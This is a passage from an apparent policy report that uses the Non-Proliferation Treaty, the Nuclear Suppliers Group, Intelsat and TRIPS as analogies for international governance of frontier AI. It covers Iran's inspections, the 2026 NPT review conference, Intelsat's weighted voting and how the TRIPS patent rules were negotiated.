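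In 2008 the group exempted India from that rule. The United States wanted closer relations with India and pressed the other members to agree, though several had objected. India promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing and to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, but it kept its weapons and its military plants. It gained access to foreign uranium and reactors, which other countries had obtained only by forgoing nuclear weapons.

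The exemption set a precedent that hurt the group's credibility, even though India would have kept its weapons anyway and inspectors now see more of its reactors than before. India had stayed out of the treaty and built a bomb, and 34 years later it got most of the commercial benefits of membership. China, which joined the group in 2004, has sold more reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, and says that an older agreement covers the sales. American objections to such sales were harder to take seriously after India's exemption.

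The NSG has grown from seven members to 48. India applied in 2016 but is still not a member, because the group decides by consensus and China has objected. India can buy from members under an exemption that the United States secured for it in 2008, but it has no vote on the group's rules.

### How much the treaty reduced proliferation

Only North Korea has ever left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *CSIS's Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from a Washington think tank. Optimists can cite this impressive record, but states that never wanted nuclear weapons had little reason not to join, so their restraint is not evidence that the treaty works.

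This selection problem can be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 states have no interest in the bomb and 20 are interested. All 100 uninterested states join the treaty, along with 10 of the interested ones. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect at all, so that half of the interested states start a weapons programme whether or not they have joined:

| | States | Weapons programmes | Share |
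| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 110 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Non-members | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Someone who compared members with non-members would conclude that the treaty cuts weapons programmes by about 91%, although it has no effect. Comparing only the states interested in a bomb would give the right answer, but researchers can't observe which governments secretly want one.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each state was to make treaty commitments in general, and adjusted for this when comparing states that had and had not ratified the NPT. States that had ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a raw comparison, but the method would miss cases where a government likes treaties in general and still wants a bomb.

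Fuhrmann and Lupu also summarized 13 earlier quantitative studies, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that the results of these studies varied. There are good reasons to doubt that statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all, a question raised in the paper's subtitle. Few states have ever tried to build a bomb, and almost every state is now a member of the treaty, so few non-members remain for comparison.

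Comparing members with non-members can also understate the treaty's effect. Export controls and pressure from the superpowers make it harder for non-members to build a bomb too, and the comparison leaves out this part of the effect. If the researcher holds governments' interest in nuclear weapons constant, the comparison also misses any effect the treaty had on that interest.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the non-proliferation regime works partly as a bargain and partly as a cartel. Most states comply because the bargain suits them, and the superpowers collude to coerce the rest. The cartel depends on the bargain because coercion takes a lot of resources. If 30 states could build a bomb and the superpowers have the resources to coerce only five, the regime works only if the other 25 comply willingly.

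Coe and Vaynman document this collusion in how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty. They also find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join or broke the rules, and they conclude that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially. In the 1970s, for instance, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which it protected, to give up plans that could have led to a bomb. Simply comparing members with non-members would miss much of this effect, because the threat of losing American protection did not depend only on the treaty.

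Daniel Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) explains why the powers would use several methods at once. States differ in how much they give up by complying. A general treaty is an easy way to bind those that give up little. States that would give up more need separate deals, with rewards or threats for each, and some would be so hard to win over that the powers would rather exclude them. If every state received the terms that the most reluctant one demanded, the powers would have to concede far too much. On this account, unequal treatment helps make wide membership possible, although states that complied in return for little may resent seeing others get more.

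If Coe and Vaynman are right, the regime should weaken when relations among the great powers worsen. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that this is already happening, as competition among the United States, Russia and China erodes the cooperation that supported non-proliferation. Two votes about Iran fit this view. Russia and China voted in favour when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The board referred Iran again in September 2026, with 23 votes in favour, but according to *Al-Ahed News' Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, Russia and China were two of the three members that voted against the resolution.

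### Whether unfairness erodes compliance

Many diplomats think that states without nuclear weapons won't keep their non-proliferation promises if the nuclear-weapon states don't disarm. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in May 2026 that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty were simply wrong to assume that those promises would hold without disarmament. According to Scheinman (2021), some governments see slow disarmament as bad faith while others see it as a result of relations among the major powers, and they also disagree about whether new disarmament treaties would change any state's decision to seek the bomb.

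The states that complain most about the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unfairness are not among the likeliest to violate it, which suggests that unfairness does not cause violations. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa form the New Agenda Coalition, which campaigns for disarmament. None of them has nuclear weapons today, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had built. The best-known violators, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran, all had serious conflicts with neighbours or the United States.

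The timing doesn't fit either. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than 80% since the mid-1980s, when there were about 70,000 warheads. North Korea left the treaty and Iran built its enrichment plants during that decline, so the reductions in American and Russian warheads evidently did not make the North Korean or Iranian government feel safe enough to stop.

Jeffrey Knopf reviewed the arguments in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) and expected disarmament to have a modest effect on nonproliferation, through several mechanisms. It could change how safe a state feels, for example, or how willing its diplomats are to support stricter rules. The second effect is easier to find. Brazil keeps its existing commitments but has refused to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and its 2008 defence strategy made new restrictions conditional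 on progress in disarmament.

The same frustration led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It bans nuclear weapons for all its members alike and requires them to keep the inspections they already accept. This was the clearest revolt against the NPT's inequality, but the treaty's supporters have stayed in the NPT and have not built nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the new treaty, so it does not bind them.

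Explanations based on security and broken promises fit North Korea better. It joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium samples did not match what it had declared. Two years later it agreed to freeze its programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, but the reactors were never finished, and the United States accused it of enriching uranium in secret. In 2003 it used the exit clause to leave the treaty, blaming American hostility. It had collected nuclear material and expertise while a member, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

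### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the final draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", though the treaty's legal obligations remain in force.

Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a very important reason the conference was stymied was a draft sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

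Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear-weapon states had meanwhile worked together to weaken the section on disarmament, removing specific commitments to reduce their arsenals and their reliance on them. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what later drafts dropped or softened, including criticism of growing arsenals, the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension doesn't entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely, and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, which had expired in February. Most states supported the treaty banning nuclear tests, and American negotiators failed to have the passage on it removed.

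Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the 2026 deadlock on the war in Iran and the five states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 the issue was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, in 2022 a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation, and in 2026 Iran.

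Goodman's reading explains the final deadlock better, since the United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia did in 2022, not angry states without nuclear weapons. But the drafts support Chatham House's point that the five nuclear-weapon states can act as a bloc when their shared privileges are at stake, even when they agree on little else. Their power over the text came from a consensus rule that gives every member the same formal veto. Ireland and its partners in the New Agenda Coalition could have used that veto too, but said afterwards that many states without nuclear weapons had shown considerable flexibility. They probably had more to lose from another failure than the five did.

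### Iran and the present state of inspections

Iran's case shows how hard it is to separate security, unfairness and mistrust. Iran began a secret nuclear programme around 2000, and an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept to the deal at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, but complied less as the sanctions intensified.

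The years after 2018 are good evidence that compliance weakens when members break their promises. In the benefit-sharing inequality, r fell because Iran had less reason to believe that it would get what the powers had promised. Broken promises can't explain the secret programme, though, which began long before the United States left the deal.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). But the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors' access shrank. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting. They haven't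 seen the sites bombed in June 2025 since those strikes.

Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons typically use. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to 10 bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they haven't been able to for about 17 months. They also don't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, near Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The *Hürriyet Daily News* article *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency can't confirm that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

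Like Iraq in the 1990s, Iran has security reasons to keep inspectors out. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Iran's position that talks on inspections can't resume while the American president threatens further attacks. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurances that inspection data will stay confidential. If Iran showed inspectors where its surviving uranium was and that information leaked, its enemies could use it to choose targets.

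The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject this argument. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they maintain that Iran can't suspend its obligations under any circumstances, and that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors away. They are right that the treaty contains no exception allowing suspension. But a legal duty to accept inspections won't make Iran expect fewer attacks, and Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the fear of attack matters more than the duty.

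Some Iranian lawmakers want to leave the treaty. Their main complaint is that membership did not protect Iran from attack by nuclear powers (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Iran has not left so far, but a senior lawmaker said in November that parliament would quickly pass an exit law if the country's leaders decided on it (Vesti.bg, *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, 2026).

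Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though in breach of its obligations, and its enemies bombed it in two wars. North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not suffered such an attack. The two countries differ in other ways, including North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul, but a government that fears the United States could easily conclude that a partial nuclear programme would put it in more danger than having no programme or a finished bomb.

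### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Nuclear inspectors mostly track material, because they would struggle to detect the assembly of a bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that assembly can happen in a small laboratory, while making the uranium or plutonium requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions. AI has a similar bottleneck in chips and large data centres.

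But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fairly stable. Grossi's estimate implies about 44 kilograms of Iran's 60% uranium per bomb, and that figure won't fall by two-thirds in a year. On Barnett's lowest estimate, the compute needed for a given AI capability does fall that fast. Uranium also can't be copied. If a state steals enough for a bomb, the owner loses it and may notice, whereas someone who steals an AI model leaves the original in place.

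Inspectors missed a great deal even though nuclear material can be counted. Iraq ran a large secret programme while a member of the NPT, and the IAEA learned its full extent only in 1991, after the Gulf War. The agency's board approved a remedy, the model Additional Protocol, in 1997. Allison and Herzog argue that detection methods tend to improve in bursts after such crises, while commercial AI improves continuously. A six-year delay after the first serious violation would be far too long for an AI agreement.

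Another difference is that private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs and could sign treaties about their own programmes. Hatz lists the role of non-state actors among the common objections to the nuclear analogy. A treaty among states could still bind companies through national law, as export rules bind the firms that make reactors. But it would be harder to enforce, because AI companies earn money from making their models more capable, and the dangerous abilities come with the useful ones. Allison and Herzog give the example of a model for spreadsheets or drug discovery that also acquires some competence in the geometry of explosives.

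Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. The reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade, so suppliers could offer a country electricity without giving it a bomb. The plants that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. With AI, inspectors would have to judge what a model can do, and retraining could change that.

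The most important difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI may be their economic value. A country without nuclear weapons can still grow rich, as Germany and Japan did, and most governments gave up little income by joining the NPT. A country that gave up frontier AI could fall behind in medicine, software and much else, so the members of an AI arrangement would have to offer more in return than the NPT did. They would probably have to offer access to the models whose spread they wanted to prevent.

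Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which methods worked for uranium but would fail for AI. Inspections are probably one such method, at least if they cover only hardware. The politics may carry over better. The NPT's members accepted unequal rules when these made their neighbours safer and required little sacrifice. States might not accept such rules in an AI treaty that required a larger economic sacrifice.

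## Intelsat: an international satellite system with weighted votes

In the early 1960s, communications satellites, unlike nuclear weapons, were expected to be very profitable. The United States had a clear lead in the technology and could have built a worldwide system alone. Instead, in 1964 it founded Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, with a small group of mostly allied countries. The members owned the satellites jointly and voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with a majority of the votes.

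Two years earlier, Congress had created the American member, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), as a private company. It had rejected one plan to leave satellites to telephone companies such as AT&T and another for government ownership. Communications companies could buy half of COMSAT's shares, and the public could buy the other half. According to Shifflet's *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (1985), each group elected six of the 15 directors, and the U.S. president appointed the other three. The country's votes in Intelsat therefore belonged to a company that had to earn a profit for its shareholders.

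### Why the United States wanted partners

US officials preparing for talks in Rome noted in the State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) that no other country had launched a communications satellite and that Europe would need several years to do so. They wanted to use American bargaining power while it was probably "at its peak". European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. The United States had go-it-alone power in Gruber's sense, as COMSAT showed when it ordered its first satellite before Intelsat existed and raised $200 million by selling shares.

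The United States still needed other countries' help to get radio frequencies, which governments allocated at conferences with one vote per country, and ground stations on foreign soil. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by researchers who favour a similar design for artificial general intelligence, adds political reasons for cooperating. Washington wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and more influence in developing countries, and imposing an American system would have spoiled both.

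Officials also feared that AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits. Because these move across the sky, a system needs many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. AT&T's system would probably have served the busy routes between the United States and Europe and left out most poorer countries. Intelsat chose geostationary satellites, which each stay above one point on the equator, nearly 36,000 kilometres up, and work with simpler ground stations.

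In *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, the historian Siddiqi (2025) reviews a history of Intelsat's origins and finds even this account too generous to Washington. Siddiqi thinks the events could equally be seen as a cynical game in which the United States gave postcolonial states small favours to secure decades of dominance. The State Department's list of aims supports both readings, since it includes service to poorer countries and a system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership".

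### Who had a seat

Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because they expected both to demand one vote per country. Nineteen countries attended the founding conference in July 1964: 15 from Western Europe (including the Vatican), and the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT had wanted to negotiate with European countries one by one, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating as a bloc. According to Forethought, Washington demanded places for Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to that bloc.

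Western European countries, too, gained more from weighted votes than most of the world did, and Britain looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model (Slotten, 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*).

The United States had repeatedly invited the Soviet Union to discuss a global system, and Moscow accepted in February 1964. The US State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended holding the talks in June, according to documents published by the department. He reasoned that negotiations with the Europeans would by then have gone far enough to make the risks of Soviet participation minimal. When the talks began, the Soviet delegates objected that the American majority was based on telephone traffic and that the members could impose harsh terms on countries that joined late. The Americans replied that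 the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

### How the votes worked

Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimated international telephone traffic, but they also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. Of the planned $200 million, the United States had to pay $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000.

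Forethought puts the opening American share of the votes at 60.1%, which is probably a slip for 61.0%. The full text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0%, as does *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. New members together could hold at most 17% of the votes, and every founder's quota shrank in proportion as they joined. A quota of 61.0% could therefore fall only to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50.5% that Forethought itself gives. A quota of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, short of a majority.

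With more than half the votes, the United States could decide routine matters alone, as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 votes besides the American ones. For four of these (the choice of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches for the first global system), the requirement fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within 60 days.

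| | At the start | With new members at 17% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Western Europe | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |
| Needed for a major decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Needed after 60 days, for some decisions | 69.5 | 59.1 |

Western Europe could at first block any major decision by voting as a bloc, because Canada, Japan and Australia could add only 8.5 votes to the American 61, which was not enough to pass it. On four matters, the requirement fell after 60 days to a level those 8.5 votes exactly met, so Europe could delay a decision but not prevent it.

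New members weakened Europe's position more than that of the United States. Once the new members held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European allies together had the 12.5% that the United States needed from other members. At 17%, the new members could supply those votes alone. Europe then needed support from others to block a decision, while the United States could always block one by itself. Admitting dozens of members can therefore strengthen a forum's most powerful member against its main rivals.

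Many newcomers also had too few votes for their own seat on the governing committee. A seat required a quota of 1.5%, which only nine of the 19 founders had, although smaller members could pool their quotas. More than 60 countries had joined by the end of the 1960s, according to a University of Otago profile of Slotten's research. If 40 newcomers had split the 17% equally, four of them would have had to pool their quotas to get one seat.

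The committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This may be because the Americans listened to their partners, but members who expect to lose a vote also have little reason to call one.

### Who gained

The 1964 agreement gave COMSAT the most obvious privilege by making it Intelsat's manager. COMSAT chose the contractors, signed the contracts and ran the satellites. The members covered its costs and paid it for its services. Contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval, but COMSAT evaluated the bids and wrote the recommendation.

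The committee and COMSAT had to award contracts for the best equipment at the best price. They had to spread the work among members according to their quotas only when bids were about equally good. This favoured American companies, which had a large lead. The same principles covered major subcontracts, which were a more realistic opening for European firms. According to COMARA (2025), an association of former COMSAT staff, Intelsat bought satellites from Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace from the late 1960s to the 1980s. But these sales are weak evidence that Intelsat entrenched American industry, since in 1965 any other buyer outside the Soviet bloc would have had to buy American too.

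Members also got technical information, though their access was more limited than Forethought's phrase "free access" suggests. They could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and related equipment. Information about rockets was excluded. A French company, for example, could use what it learned to bid for Intelsat's next satellite, but not to build a competing system.

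Customers benefited as Intelsat's annual charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to about $5,000 in 1980, even though American consumer prices more than doubled. But newer satellites carried far more calls, so costs would probably have fallen under any owner.

Poorer countries paid the same rates as rich ones, and countries that didn't join could still lease channels. But a country without a ground station had to rely on a neighbour's, and only 28 members had stations by the end of the 1960s. According to NASA, much of the early traffic served its own communications network, and the Indian Ocean had no coverage until the third generation of satellites. Poorer countries probably still did better than they would have under AT&T's plan, which offered most of them nothing.

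The American armed forces gained less than they had hoped. In early 1964 the Defense Department and COMSAT discussed sharing a satellite system, with about half its capacity reserved for the US government. European officials called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join on those terms. James O'Connell, President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, warned that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The armed forces built a separate system instead, which shows that the partners had some influence even before they could vote.

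### Keeping rivals out

The 1964 agreement aimed at a single global system, and the United States could protect that aim because it controlled the rockets. The White House's *Johnson Directive* (1965) allowed the United States to decline to share space technology with other countries. A 1967 revision, in the White House's *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)*, restricted help with satellites that would conflict with the single system and applied the same limits to launches. France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974 and had to promise not to use the satellite commercially. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979.

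This is probably the clearest case of Intelsat itself adding to American power. The United States could have refused launches without Intelsat, but membership let it justify a refusal with a principle that its allies had signed.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1968 proposed a rival, Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote. Its founders signed an agreement in 1971, but the system stayed tiny compared with Intelsat. The Soviet Union needed an international network less because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. The two systems weren't completely separate. *No Heavenly Bodies*, by Evans and Lundgren, traces how satellite infrastructure also spread across the Iron Curtain.

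Other outsiders objected without building anything. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, eight countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Siddiqi cites the declaration as evidence that many developing countries resisted the system. The eight countries could not enforce their claim, and Intelsat's satellites stayed in place.

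### Why the terms changed in 1973

The founders had agreed in 1964 to negotiate a permanent arrangement later. The committee had to report on the options by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Negotiators aimed to finish by 1970, but the new agreement did not take effect until February 1973.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American share of votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | At most 40% |
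| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| Assembly of member states | None | One vote per state |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The assembly was the least important of these changes. It discussed general policy, while a board with weighted votes ran the satellites. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American government paper on the talks, proposed an assembly "of low key importance" and keeping COMSAT as manager at least for the time being. American officials got roughly the assembly they wanted, but COMSAT lost its role as manager.

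The promise to renegotiate explains why talks began in 1969, but not why the United States accepted these terms. The 1964 agreement had no expiry date, so if the talks had failed, it would have stayed in force with the American majority intact. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows that the new terms needed the approval of two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States had more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the new agreement.

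The spread of satellite technology seems to have come too late to explain the new agreement. According to a European Space Agency history, the United States still controlled the technology at the beginning of the 1970s. The first European communications satellite flew only after the agreement took effect. But negotiators may have expected the American lead to shrink. Shifflet thinks the US government expected to keep its monopoly and to have COMSAT run the system indefinitely. The officials who wrote in 1964 that American bargaining power might be at its peak evidently had doubts.

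Allied bargaining power best explains the terms. The other members controlled the ground stations and telephone networks at the other end of every American international call, and France wanted regional systems. Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that international institutions are more willing to change when they face competition, and Intelsat is one of his cases. If the United States had insisted on keeping its majority, its partners would have had a reason to leave as soon as they could launch their own satellites. Japan and Australia, two of the countries Washington had brought in to counterbalance Europe, proposed the compromise behind the final text.

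The allies still needed the promise to renegotiate, because without it they would have had to persuade the United States to reopen a deal that suited it. State Department officials had predicted that Europe might demand assurances about the permanent terms in exchange for letting COMSAT manage the system at first. COMSAT News (1969) explained the temporary deal in more neutral terms, saying that the technology was developing too fast for anyone to foresee everything that would matter.

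By the time the United States gave up its majority, the members had already made many of the important decisions. They had chosen geostationary satellites and built ground stations to match, and American manufacturers had years of experience in supplying them. Forethought sees this as the United States deliberately trading later influence for early control. If so, a review clause is a weaker safeguard than it looks when the lasting decisions come early.

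### Competition and privatisation

Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and Europe, the Arab states and Indonesia later set up systems of their own. The most serious challenge came from the United States, where companies asked in 1983 for permission to compete with Intelsat. *The Great Satellite Shootout*, by Cowhey and Aronson, describes the company leading them, Orion, as having no satellites and no known customers. President Reagan approved separate systems in 1984, letting private firms break up the single system that the United States had once used its rockets to protect.

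The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and took away much of the telephone traffic. Pfeifenberger and Houthakker (1996), in *Does Intelsat Face Effective Competition in the Provision of its Services?*, found that Intelsat's market shares were falling rapidly worldwide and that it could no longer act as a monopolist.

Equal prices then became a reason for rich members to withdraw their support. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices on busy routes, it had to cut them in poorer countries too, where calls would otherwise have cost much more. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill. Congress passed a law in 2000 to promote privatisation, and a private company took over the satellites in July 2001.

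The governments kept an organisation called ITSO, which has 149 member states. It monitors whether the company meets its public-service obligations but doesn't run any satellites. Via Satellite (2024) reported that SES, a Luxembourg company, was buying Intelsat, and SES completed the purchase in 2025.

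## The TRIPS agreement: patent rules shaped by a few companies and states

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) sets minimum rules for patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets. It took effect in 1995 and binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). More than 100 governments accepted it, but a few governments and companies did the most to shape the text. The forum wasn't strictly closed, because WTO members normally decide by consensus and don't have weighted votes like Intelsat's.

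Older treaties left countries largely free to decide what inventors could patent and for how long. India used this freedom to build a drug industry that copied foreign medicines and sold them cheaply. Its chief negotiator, A.V. Ganesan, describes the Indian law in Watal and Taubman (2015), in *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement*, a collection of negotiators' memoirs. TRIPS required almost the opposite:

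| | India's Patents Act of 1970 | TRIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a drug company can patent | Only the process of making a medicine | The medicine and the process |
| Length of a medicine patent | 7 years | 20 years from filing |
| Use without the owner's consent | Automatic, for a royalty of at most 4% | Only under a compulsory licence, usually granted case by case |

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for payment to the owner. TRIPS obliges governments to enforce intellectual property rights in their courts and at their borders. If a country breaks the rules and ignores a WTO ruling, the country that complained can retaliate against unrelated exports, for example by putting tariffs on shirts in a dispute about medicine patents.

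### A dozen companies and their proposal

In 1986 about a dozen American companies, including Pfizer, IBM, Merck and General Motors, formed the Intellectual Property Committee. A new round of world trade talks, the Uruguay Round, was about to begin under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. The companies wanted it to cover patents and copyrights. Sell (2003), in *Private Power, Public Law*, argues that they succeeded because they understood a subject that few trade officials knew, and because they presented their own losses from copying as a national trade problem. (AI developers have a similar advantage over governments.)

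The committee then won over the main business federations of Europe and Japan, UNICE and Keidanren. In June 1988 the three groups published a joint proposal based on the existing laws of industrialised countries. Sell concludes that the companies got most of what they wanted. The Corner House's *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* goes further and attributes the agreement to a small group that captured American trade policy.

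The timing only partly supports Sell's account. The European Community had hesitated to negotiate on patent standards but agreed in mid-1988, around the time of the joint proposal. But Congress had made weak patent protection abroad a ground for trade sanctions in 1984, two years before the companies formed their committee. The dollar had almost doubled in value between 1978 and 1985, which hurt American exporters and made the US government receptive to complaints about foreign copying.

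Sell warns against crediting the agreement entirely to twelve powerful men. Pfizer also led a campaign for strong rules on foreign investment in the same trade talks, with disappointing results. This suggests that corporate money and access alone were not enough to win the patent rules.

### What the negotiators remember

The memoirs describe a less one-sided negotiation. Mogens Peter Carl, who led the European team, recalls that European drug companies were lukewarm at first and that private pressure on his team was limited. John Gero of Canada thinks most of the bargaining took place among rich countries. India opposed the United States on patents, as Canada did, but sided with it on copyright.

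Governments were slower to unite than companies. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada tried to write a common draft but found their positions too far apart. By the spring of 1990, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Switzerland had each submitted a comprehensive draft, and 14 developing countries, including India, Brazil and China, had jointly submitted a fifth. The chair's staff combined them. Much of the bargaining then took place in groups of ten rich and ten developing countries, or five of each, and the chair reported back to everyone else.

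The United States did not get everything it asked for. In late 1993 it proposed five changes to the nearly finished text, including earlier protection for drugs still under development. The other governments accepted none of them, though the United States did obtain a last-minute limit on compulsory licences for semiconductor technology.

These officials had reason to remember the talks as fair, since they had written the agreement and the WTO published their book. Yet even Carl says that discussion soon moved from whether to protect patents to how to protect them. Developing countries won exceptions and delays, but not the right to keep refusing patents on medicines, which was what India had wanted most.

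### Why poorer countries signed

India resisted until April 1989, when it agreed to negotiate on patent standards. Ganesan names American pressure as the main reason. The United States was threatening to retaliate against Indian exports, including clothing, and the exporters asked why they should suffer for a dispute about drugs. He adds that India wanted to open its economy and that other developing countries were giving up their resistance.

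Resisting alone could be worse for a country than joining a worldwide agreement. When Chile proposed a new patent law in 1990, the American drug manufacturers' association rejected it as inadequate, and the Chilean government rewrote it. A worldwide agreement at least let countries like Chile bargain together. It would also require governments to go through a court-like procedure before imposing trade sanctions.

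The most effective pressure came at the end of the trade talks, when the WTO agreement replaced the old GATT with a new one and governments had to accept the whole package, including TRIPS. According to Adrian Otten, the GATT official who ran the secretariat's work on TRIPS, a government that stayed out would lose its existing trade rights. This is a clear case of go-it-alone power, because the large trading economies could end the old arrangement.

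In return, rich countries promised developing countries that they would phase out their limits on textile imports by 2005, the same year that countries like India had to start granting patents on medicines. Otten says the matching dates were no coincidence. Carl doubts that negotiators made such specific trades, but he agrees that they used the prospect of better access for farm goods as an argument for TRIPS.

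### Estimates of who gained

The best-known early estimate comes from McCalman (2001), *Reaping What you Sow*, which used inventors' decisions about where to patent to infer roughly what patents were worth in each country. An inventor who pays to file in Brazil, for example, presumably expects protection there to be worth more than the fee. McCalman then worked out how much more the patents would be worth if every country met the TRIPS standard, and who owned them.

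Using patents from 1988, he estimated that the United States gained about $4.5 billion on balance. Developing countries lost money on balance, as did Canada, Britain and Japan. He assumed that TRIPS did not change the amount of invention, so his estimate covers only the money it moved from users of existing kinds of technology to the owners.

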